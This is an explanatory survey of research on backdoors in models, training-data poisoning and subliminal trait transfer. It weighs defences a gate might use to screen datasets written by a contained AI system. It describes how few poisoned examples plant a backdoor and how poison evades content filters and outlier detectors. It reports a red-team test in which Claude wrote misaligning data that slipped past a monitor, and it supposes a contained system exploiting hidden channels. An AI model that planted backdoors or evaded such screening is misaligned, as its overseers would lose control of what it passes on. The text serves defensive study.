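Goldwasser and colleagues considered several remedies. The trainer could prove that it had carried out the training correctly, using random numbers that the customer supplied or could verify. This adds a lot of work, and it helps only if the customer already knows how to train the model and lacks only the computing power. Training the finished model a little more may not help, since some of the backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the attacker will make to an input.

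### Follow-ups in 2026

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the undetectable lattice-based backdoor from 2022 gave the key holder no advantage. They define a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an outsider can efficiently do without the key. A strength above 1 means that the key gives an advantage. The 2022 backdoor had a strength below 1, so an outsider could do better than the key holder.

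Their own result covers deep networks and a different kind of backdoor, with which the key holder can pair any input with a very different one that the network treats as almost identical. This could cause false alarms or missed detections in a sensitive system. The strength grows exponentially with n/m, where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of values that the network's first layer reduces them to. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about

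√(m/n),

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million inputs to 100 values, that is 0.01.

The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and inputs that are whole numbers within a fixed range. Many networks train their first layer, so the theorem does not cover them.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports results for more standard image classifiers. Three detection tools had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of images, the altered models' accuracy was within 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of a clean model's. A loss near 8.5 points might reveal the backdoor, but only if the gate had a clean model for comparison.

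These results apply to a trainer who can tamper with the training process or the finished weights. Backdoors planted through training data alone are probably easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected this in 2022, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also separates the two kinds of backdoor.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender may be able to recognise a backdoor's trigger when somebody uses it, even if nobody can tell whether the model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and then alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function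 with its trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of failure is dε, up to a constant factor. Here ε is the fraction of answers the attacker changes, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is 100 and the attacker changes one answer in a million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games.

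With realistic computing power, the type of function matters much more. For decision trees of moderate size, with every input equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running one tree. For general circuits, which can represent almost any computation, Christiano and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists.

In the game, the trigger is random because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose it. A contained system could choose its own trigger, so this defence is weaker at a gate than the theorem implies.

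### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The method grew out of an older way of correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 47. The program computes 20 + 47 = 67 and 30 − 47 = −17, which becomes 83 when it adds 100 to make the result positive. It then adds 67 and 83 to get 150, and keeps the last two digits, 50. All three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99 per cent of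 the time. This works even if the program is always wrong about 20 + 30, because the method does not depend on that particular sum.

For trained models, the guarantee is that the cleaned model hardly depends on which accurate model the defender started with. In its strongest form,

TV(G, G*) ≤ μ(s),

where G is the distribution of cleaned models and G* is a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the supplied one. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that G and G* give to any event, and μ(s) becomes negligible as the security setting s increases. This is canonical form for models. It removes the backdoor and almost any message in the contained system's choice of model.

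The strongest form works when the true relationship between yes-or-no inputs and the answer is close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a weighted sum of simple patterns, none with a very small weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. The defender queries the supplied model to learn which patterns matter, then builds a new model by working out their weights from trusted data. Only the choice of patterns carries over from the supplied model.

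The theorem requires every combination of inputs to be equally common and the supplied model to be extremely accurate already. If the true relationship is a decision tree that needs at most three questions to reach an answer, the model can be wrong on at most about one in 2,300 inputs. If the tree needs up to ten questions, the limit is about one in 38 million.

A weaker form cleans one answer at a time and works for numerical predictions. If the true relationship is close to a weighted sum of n inputs, the defender can query the model at random points on a line through the input they care about and estimate the answer from the results. This needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. But errors can grow by a factor of 20n, so with 100 inputs the supplied model must usually be 2,000 times as precise as the answer the defender wants. An attacker can still move the answer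 within the remaining margin of error. A refined version prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer if the errors in the real data are harmless noise.

The method also extends to polynomials, which can include products and powers of the inputs. For a polynomial of degree d with n inputs, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is 160,000 for degree 2 and 100 inputs.

The defender can test the supplied model's accuracy on fresh examples, but generally has to assume that the true relationship has the right form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether broader kinds of real-world data would work. They also show that if the relationship has no structure, cleaning a model only by querying it is no more efficient than training a new one. Operators in that position would do better to train the model themselves, with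 trusted data and their own random numbers.

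## Screening a dataset for planted examples

Operators who train a model themselves avoid backdoors that a dishonest trainer could build into the weights, but the model still learns from data that a contained AI system may have written. Using AI systems to write training data is already close to normal practice. According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for future ones. Screening such a dataset before release requires judging effects that appear only after somebody trains a model on it.

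### How a few examples create a backdoor

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its weights to make the text in its training data more likely. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on 100,000 conversations. In 300 of them, the customer mentions one rare product code and the assistant grants a full refund without asking questions. The model can learn to grant refunds whenever it sees the code. The other 99,700 conversations never mention the code, so they don't correct this habit. Ordinary tests won't include the code either, so they won't reveal the habit.

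In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data mattered much more than their share of it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

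The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of them. A share of 0.1 per cent would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples after the main training. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked.

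Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from the main training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not test models above 13 billion parameters or complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular situations. The result also does not hold for every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied a subtler kind for which the share of poisoned examples did matter. In its tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000.

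Spot checks are unreliable for finding small numbers of bad examples. If 250 of 100,000 examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. If the same 250 were among roughly 155 million documents, the size of the largest collection in the study, the chance would be about one in 600.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

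Developers usually mix data from several sources, and mixing clean data with bad data can strengthen the bad data's effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported this finding in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on examples of an assistant cheating at small tasks. Under the condition meant to set off bad behaviour, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before the training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. Under ordinary conditions it stayed at about 4.5 per cent, so a standard safety test would probably have missed the change.

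The effect was stronger in a simple image classifier. When trained on 500 poisoned pictures, it gave the attacker's chosen answer for 9.8 per cent of the test pictures that carried the trigger. This rose to 60.5 per cent after the researchers added 9,000 clean pictures to the training data.

Not all clean data had this effect. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and developers often combine similar datasets. When the clean examples were school mathematics problems, only 6.0 per cent of answers were misaligned. The study used small language models, and in nearly all the experiments the researchers trained only a small add-on to the model rather than all its weights. They did not test the main training stage.

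Operators who test a dataset by itself can underestimate its effect after release, because they may not know what a later user will mix it with. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal which source an example came from, much as a gate puts programs into canonical form, but they have not tested this.

### Content filters

A content filter removes examples that look suspicious. Draganov and colleagues tested one that looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect data, and another that uses an AI model to judge each example. Both filters caught every poisoned example in a standard test set with a conspicuous planted phrase. The word filter flagged nothing else. The AI judge also flagged 6 per cent of the other examples, but these were objectionable for different reasons.

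The two filters don't always catch the same things. On another poisoned dataset, the word filter caught nothing and the AI judge caught everything, although both were set up with knowledge of the attack.

Neither method caught more than 6 per cent of the examples in data that carried a bias without any suspicious content, even when the AI judge had a full description of the attack and its target. The basic versions flagged 4 and 8 per cent of a clean dataset, so the few correct flags were probably little better than chance.

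A contained system might also write its data specifically to get past the filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of this at Anthropic. The researchers asked Claude for training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor much like the company's own. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided, such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Still, the experiment closely matches the case of a contained system that writes a dataset and learns whether the gate accepts it.

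A gate can at least avoid giving the system practice at passing the filter by not reporting its decisions back to the system. Each "accept" or "refuse" can reveal up to 1 bit about the filter, so 1,000 attempts could reveal up to 1,000 bits. Withholding this feedback would help less against a system that can guess how the filter works and build its own imitation.

Even a very good filter may leave too many bad examples in the dataset. If the system plants 100,000 and the filter catches 99 per cent, 1,000 remain, which is four times the number that Souly and colleagues needed.

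### Outlier detection

Outlier detection compares the examples with one another. Software converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its content, then looks for examples that are far from the rest or form a separate cluster.

Draganov and colleagues tried four such methods on the data that had got past their filters. They then trained GPT-4.1 mini on what was left and asked it 50 questions about its favourites. The table shows how often it named the target the poisoned data was meant to promote. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

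| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Ronald Reagan | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% removed at random | 66% | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| AI judge that knew the attack | 46% | 32% | 68% | 55% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 36% | 78% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 36% | 82% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 32% | 68% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 36% | 56% | 0% |

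With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. None of the four outlier methods (the rows from activation clustering to isolation forest) came close to removing the bias. The classifier in the last row removed it for one target out of four, but it was trained on real samples of the poison, which a gate would not have.

An outlier detector needs an ordinary majority to compare examples against. In these tests, every example came from a model with the bias, so there was no such majority. A dataset written entirely by a contained system has the same problem. Mixing in trusted data would supply a majority, but that may not be enough. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most defences at the training stage are largely ineffective against poisoned examples that look statistically normal.

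### Trial training

The gate can also train a model on the data and examine the result. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) did this with full-sized commercial models. They gave an AI auditor the dataset and the model before and after training, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested the auditor on five benign datasets and eight harmful ones chosen because basic content moderation could not detect them. The auditor examined each case 20 times.

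With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2 per cent of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for an auditor that could only read the data. Training a model helped because the auditor could look for clues in the data and then test them on the model. Standard safety questions often failed to reveal the harm.

These rates depend heavily on where the operators set the alarm threshold. A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is a single false alarm in the 100 audits of benign cases. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the same auditor caught only 6.2 per cent of the harmful cases, while one with fewer tools caught 45.3 per cent.

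A trial on a small model would take less compute. The results of Souly and colleagues give some support for this approach, since small and large models picked up the backdoor from the same number of documents. But the trial would have to use the whole dataset, because a one-tenth sample would contain only about 25 of 250 planted documents, and even 100 were too few to create the backdoor in their experiments. Small models can also be less sensitive to planted examples. When Draganov and colleagues tested 30 targets, the bias took hold for more of them in a model with 27 billion parameters than in models with 12 billion or 4 billion.

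The testers also need to find the trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked trained models about their preferences and had an AI judge look for anything odd. The judge flagged models with a constant bias every time and a clean model 30 per cent of the time, but it did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Treutlein and colleagues had better results. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. However, the three models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

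### Deep partition aggregation

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee and don't need to recognise bad examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one that works by voting:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, called shards. The rule looks only at that example, so adding others cannot move it.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
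3. For each new question, the models vote and the most popular answer wins. Another fixed rule settles ties.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. Each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is therefore safe against

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

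added or removed examples. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one.

Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18. Six bad examples can change at most six votes, making it 26 to 24, so the answer stays the same. A seventh could tie the vote at 25 to 25, so the guarantee covers seven examples if ties go to the original winner and six if they don't. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different shard. The guarantee therefore covers only three edits under either tie rule.

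Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. With 50 models, the vote was right for 70 per cent of the test pictures. For about half of the test pictures, the vote was guaranteed to stay right even if nine training examples were added or removed. Using more models raises the maximum possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but gives each model less training data. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 56 per cent, and the guarantee for half of the pictures fell to five examples.

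Nine examples out of 50,000 is not many, but there may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting of this kind comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models need as little data as possible to learn. The guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out.

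Text is harder to protect than single answers, because changing one word affects all the words after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to text and added a guarantee against particular harmful outputs. Suppose 50 models vote on an AI agent's next action, with 30 for "refuse", 15 for "ask a person" and 5 for "pay". Eight changed votes could make "ask a person" win, but it would take 13 to make "pay" win, so the guarantee against the dangerous action is stronger than the guarantee against any change.

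Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee some of an agent's tool calls even if an attacker had modified 0.5 per cent of the training data. Their guarantees assume the worst case, in which one bad example completely controls a shard's vote. In practical backdoor attacks, voting cut the success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main drawback is speed, since many models have to run to produce each answer.

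All these guarantees assume that only a few examples are bad. With 50 models, the guarantee can never cover more than 25 examples. A contained system that wrote all 50,000 examples would have about 1,000 in every shard, and could give all 50 models the same backdoor. The models would vote 50 to 0 for the wrong answer, and the formula would give that answer the highest possible rating. The rating would be correct, because changing 25 examples would not alter the answer, but it would not help the operators, because no clean dataset is within 25 changes of theirs.

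### Provenance and agreement between sources

Provenance records show where each training example came from. If a model later misbehaves, its developer can use them to find the suspect data and retrain without it. The records are less useful for screening a dataset before release, because if the whole dataset came from one contained system, they show only that every example is suspect.

Records are more useful when several sources supply data for the same task. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that a bad source may corrupt everything it contributes. Limits based on a number of examples don't cover that case. They train a separate model on each source's data and have the models write new answers together, keeping only what the models agree on. They then train a fresh model on those answers.

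In the simplest version, the software gives each possible next word the lowest probability any of the models gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. If one model gives a supplier's name a 60 per cent chance and two others give it 5 per cent, the combined figure before rescaling is 5 per cent, so one source can't make the name likely on its own. In experiments with language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method reduced planted phrases and unsafe medical advice while preserving the skills the sources shared.

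The method works only if more sources teach the wanted skill than share any one unwanted behaviour. Copies of the same contained system would not count as separate sources, because they could all plant the same behaviour. The operators would need data for the same task from unrelated systems or from people, which they can't get if only the contained system can produce it.

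## Traits that pass through screened training data

Data poisoning depends on particular examples, so a perfect filter could in principle remove it. In subliminal learning, a model can acquire another model's traits from data as bland as lists of numbers, so there may be no particular examples for a filter to remove. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

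### The owl experiment

The experiment uses two copies of the same language model. The researchers give one copy, the "teacher", a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by instructing it to, for example, love owls. The teacher then writes data on a narrow subject, such as continuations of number lists. The researchers delete every answer that mentions the trait or departs from a strict format, which leaves answers like "285, 574, 384". Finally, they fine-tune the other copy, the "student", on the remaining answers, without showing it the teacher's instruction.

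The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, while students of a teacher with no favourite named the same one 12 per cent of the time. Both groups trained on numbers, so that alone can't explain the difference.

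Students also picked up more worrying traits. Those trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked harmless, but students trained on it still became misaligned. Students of well-behaved teachers did not. Computer code also transmitted traits.

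Cloud and colleagues tried three ways of finding the traits in the data, and none worked reliably. They asked language models to classify the examples, put many examples into a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves.

### A shared starting point

The data usually affected only students built on the same base model as the teacher. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student, but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Transfer also failed between most of the OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting weights.

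Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If a student and a teacher start with the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. Let Δ_T be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change from the student's first step. Then

Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. A positive total means that the student has moved in the teacher's direction. The total is zero if the outputs reveal nothing about the teacher's change.

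Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a tiny model with two weights, both 0. The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Training changes the teacher's weights to 0.1 and 0.3. The student then trains on the inputs 1 and −1, for which the teacher's output is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. A small step towards that output changes the student's weights by −0.02 and 0.02. The first weight has moved away from the teacher's, but multiplying each change by the teacher's change to the same weight and adding the results gives 0.1 × (−0.02) + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.004. Because this sum is positive and the step is small, the student's weights are closer to the teacher's overall.

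The theorem covers only one training step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps may not keep the same direction. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the share of that change that the student eventually recovers. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it does not apply directly to the owl experiment, where the teacher had the student's original weights and an extra instruction.

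A small image network provides better evidence for the theorem. A student learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying some of its teacher's outputs, although none of those outputs named digits and it trained on no pictures of them. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this case and finds that the pull towards the teacher weakens when the student copies only a few outputs of a wide network.

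A weight in the same position can have different functions in two networks with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likens the path between a teacher's preference and its numbers to a random network. A student can recover the preference from the numbers only if it contains the same random path.

### No intent needed

In steganography, a sender chooses a message and hides it, but nobody asked the teacher in the owl experiment to hide anything. It continued lists of numbers, and its instruction slightly altered which numbers it picked. The theorem holds whatever the teacher's aims are.

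A fully cooperative contained AI system could therefore pass on a flaw that its operators have not discovered. If they monitored its reasoning for plans to smuggle something out, they would find none. Testing the system itself for unwanted traits may be more useful, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) suggest in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. A system that understood the effect could also exploit it, and its data might look the same as a cooperative system's.

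### Four explanations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises early work on how numbers can carry a preference. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers and words are linked inside the model by accident, which they called token entanglement. Training that makes a particular number more likely might then also make "owl" more likely. However, Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued when student models trained only on tokens without such links.

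Schrodi and colleagues instead proposed that the trait passes through divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher both continue a list with 482 and 971, but the first then writes 675 and the second 657. Only the last number distinguishes the two teachers. When researchers exclude such tokens from training, most of the effect disappears. This is good evidence that these tokens carry most of the signal, but it doesn't explain how training on a few numbers makes a student love owls.

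Blank and colleagues explain that step with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They found that an instruction such as "you love cats" works much like adding one vector, and that the student learns a similar vector in training. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing the training numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Cancelling the learned vector in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

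This account also predicts which traits transfer. In a Qwen model tested with 16 animals, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favourite, and students did not learn those preferences. The account helps explain why transfer between models usually fails. A model's own vectors made it better at predicting numbers it had written under the same instruction, but vectors from OLMo, another model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

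Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues start from a pattern in language models' probabilities. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), they write it as

log Pr(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩,

where the left side is the log of the probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under the standing instruction s. On the right, ψ and φ turn the texts into lists of numbers, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If this "log-linearity" holds, almost every example leans slightly towards or away from any given instruction, even one on a different subject. Thousands of slight leanings in the same direction can add up to a noticeable change.

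To test this, Aden-Ali and colleagues used an existing dataset of better and worse answers, so no teacher had to write any data. They scored each pair by how strongly it leaned towards an instruction and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Some students trained on these pairs answered in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish, and others took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also passed between model families.

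These explanations mostly fit together because they cover different stages of the process. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, connected several of them by measuring how strongly each example leaned towards a trait and how far the student then moved towards it. The correlation was 0.05 to 0.27 for a single training step, but 0.77 to 0.85 after 200 steps. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the later figures compare averages for ten groups of examples, which removes much of the noise.

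Researchers disagree about how much a single vector can explain. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the best single vector they found reached only 48.8 per cent. On counts higher than any in the training examples, accuracy was 11.1 per cent for the student and zero for the vector.

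They also tested the student on a skill it could not have had before, imitating a small network with random weights. The student's answers accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. Lecture notes from MIT describe subliminal effects as amplifying tendencies that a model already has, which seems right for a fondness for owls but is hard to apply to imitating a random network.

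### When the effect disappears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel. Most subliminal learning experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Nief and colleagues found the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights.

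How often the trait appeared also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4 per cent of the time when given the standing instruction used in training, which told it that it was Qwen. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. A test that omits or changes the instruction could therefore miss a trait that the student would show in use.

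*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim about LoRA. It reports that the earlier studies had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for add-ons of every size. With a suitable rate, small add-ons picked up the trait from 10,000 examples. Large add-ons and full training needed more distinct examples, up to a million in the largest test. Training 40 times on the same 10,000 examples worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

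The reply is convincing on this point because it reproduced the original pattern before removing it. Dataset size therefore matters for a gate. A company that trains all of a model's weights on a few thousand examples faces less risk than one that trains them on millions.

The same author found that a trait can be present before it shows in the student's answers. In one run, the student almost never answered "cat" during the first thousand steps, but the probability it gave to "cat" rose throughout. A gate that trains a trial model should check these probabilities as well as count answers.

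### Filters and faithful paraphrase

Content filters did not stop the transfer in the owl experiment, even though they left only correctly formatted numbers. Gisler and colleagues ran a stricter test with ordinary sentences. They instructed a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love a particular animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the rest.

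In another version, the sentences attacked the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student named the animal than a student whose teacher had no favourite did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
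| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

In a further check, another model rejected only about 2 per cent of the paraphrases of unrelated sentences. A few words looked suspicious at first. For example, "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, but each use suited its sentence. Gisler and colleagues concede that subtle differences in meaning may remain and that no people had rated the paraphrases. But hidden meaning is an unlikely explanation, because the content of the sentences against dolphins should have pushed the student the other way.

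In this experiment, the model with the trait wrote the paraphrases. The result is a strong reason not to use a copy of the contained system to paraphrase data at a gate, but an unrelated model's paraphrase might still work, because it would replace the teacher's choices of words. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal in the original study, and cites Schrodi and colleagues for a similar result with paraphrase. However, Gisler and colleagues say that Schrodi and colleagues' experiment paraphrased the student's task prompts, so there is little evidence on whether paraphrasing the data removes the trait.

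### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, whatever the example is about. It compares the change in weights that the example would cause with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this method in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each model.

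They ranked the data with each method, then trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. They compared the difference between these students with the difference between a fully trained student and an untrained model. A result of 1 means the two differences were equal, and 0 means the ranking was useless.

The best method, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. When it ranked whole examples, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. With one Qwen model, it worked well for dogs but much less well for elephants, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain the difference. The other two methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the tests.

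Selecting divergence tokens generally worked better than attribution for individual tokens. But the researchers could find divergence tokens only by comparing teachers with different favourites, and a gate's operators may not have such teachers. Attribution also needs examples of the behaviour to search for, so it can help only operators who already suspect a particular trait.

### Consensus among several teachers

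The consensus method of Narang and colleagues keeps what models trained on separate sources agree on, and it does not require anyone to name the trait. For subliminal learning, they used a rule that starts from the original model's probabilities. For example, the original model might give a word a 10 per cent chance. If training on one source raises this to 40 per cent and training on another leaves it at 10, the rule uses 10. If training on the two sources raises it to 30 and 40 per cent, the rule uses 30. The software then rescales the probabilities, as in the method's simplest version.

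In the test, both sources taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One source also contained numbers from a panda-loving teacher, and the other, numbers from an eagle-loving teacher. The final student added the joke 86.17 per cent of the time. It named the two animals, in total, only 0.55 percentage points more often than the original model.

The researchers also combined the predictions of commercial models instructed to prefer different animals. This reduced the excess preference from 64–75 per cent to 2.3 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and from 34–41 per cent to 1.5 per cent for Kimi K2.6. This test involved no training, so the figures support the rule for combining predictions but not the whole method.

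The sources never shared a preference in these tests, whereas datasets from a single contained system would probably all carry the same trait.

### Discovering an unknown trait

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use that consistency as a clue. Their method in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (2026), called STIFLE, needs several datasets on different subjects from the same teacher. The operators train the original model separately on each dataset and compare the resulting changes in weights. The useful skills should vary from one dataset to another, while the trait should appear in all of them to about the same degree. The estimated direction of the trait is

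û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖,

where Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S measures how the changes vary around that average. Dividing by the length ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖ gives the direction a standard length of 1.

In the simplest case, the formula divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose three datasets push the model towards owls by 9, 10 and 11 units, and towards better mathematics by 0, 20 and 40. Mathematics has the larger average, 20 against 10. But its variance is about 267, compared with 0.67 for owls, so owls have the much higher ratio, 15 against 0.075.

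Egan and colleagues created datasets for ten tasks, including code, news summaries and lists of colours. They estimated the trait's direction from nine and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. At some strength, removal eliminated the animal preference without harming the student's performance on the task. When they amplified the direction instead, the student mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Operators could use this to identify a trait without first guessing what it is.

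STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The tests used one 7-billion-parameter model with small add-ons, and the traits were always active. A trait that appears only under certain conditions may not be consistent enough for STIFLE to find.

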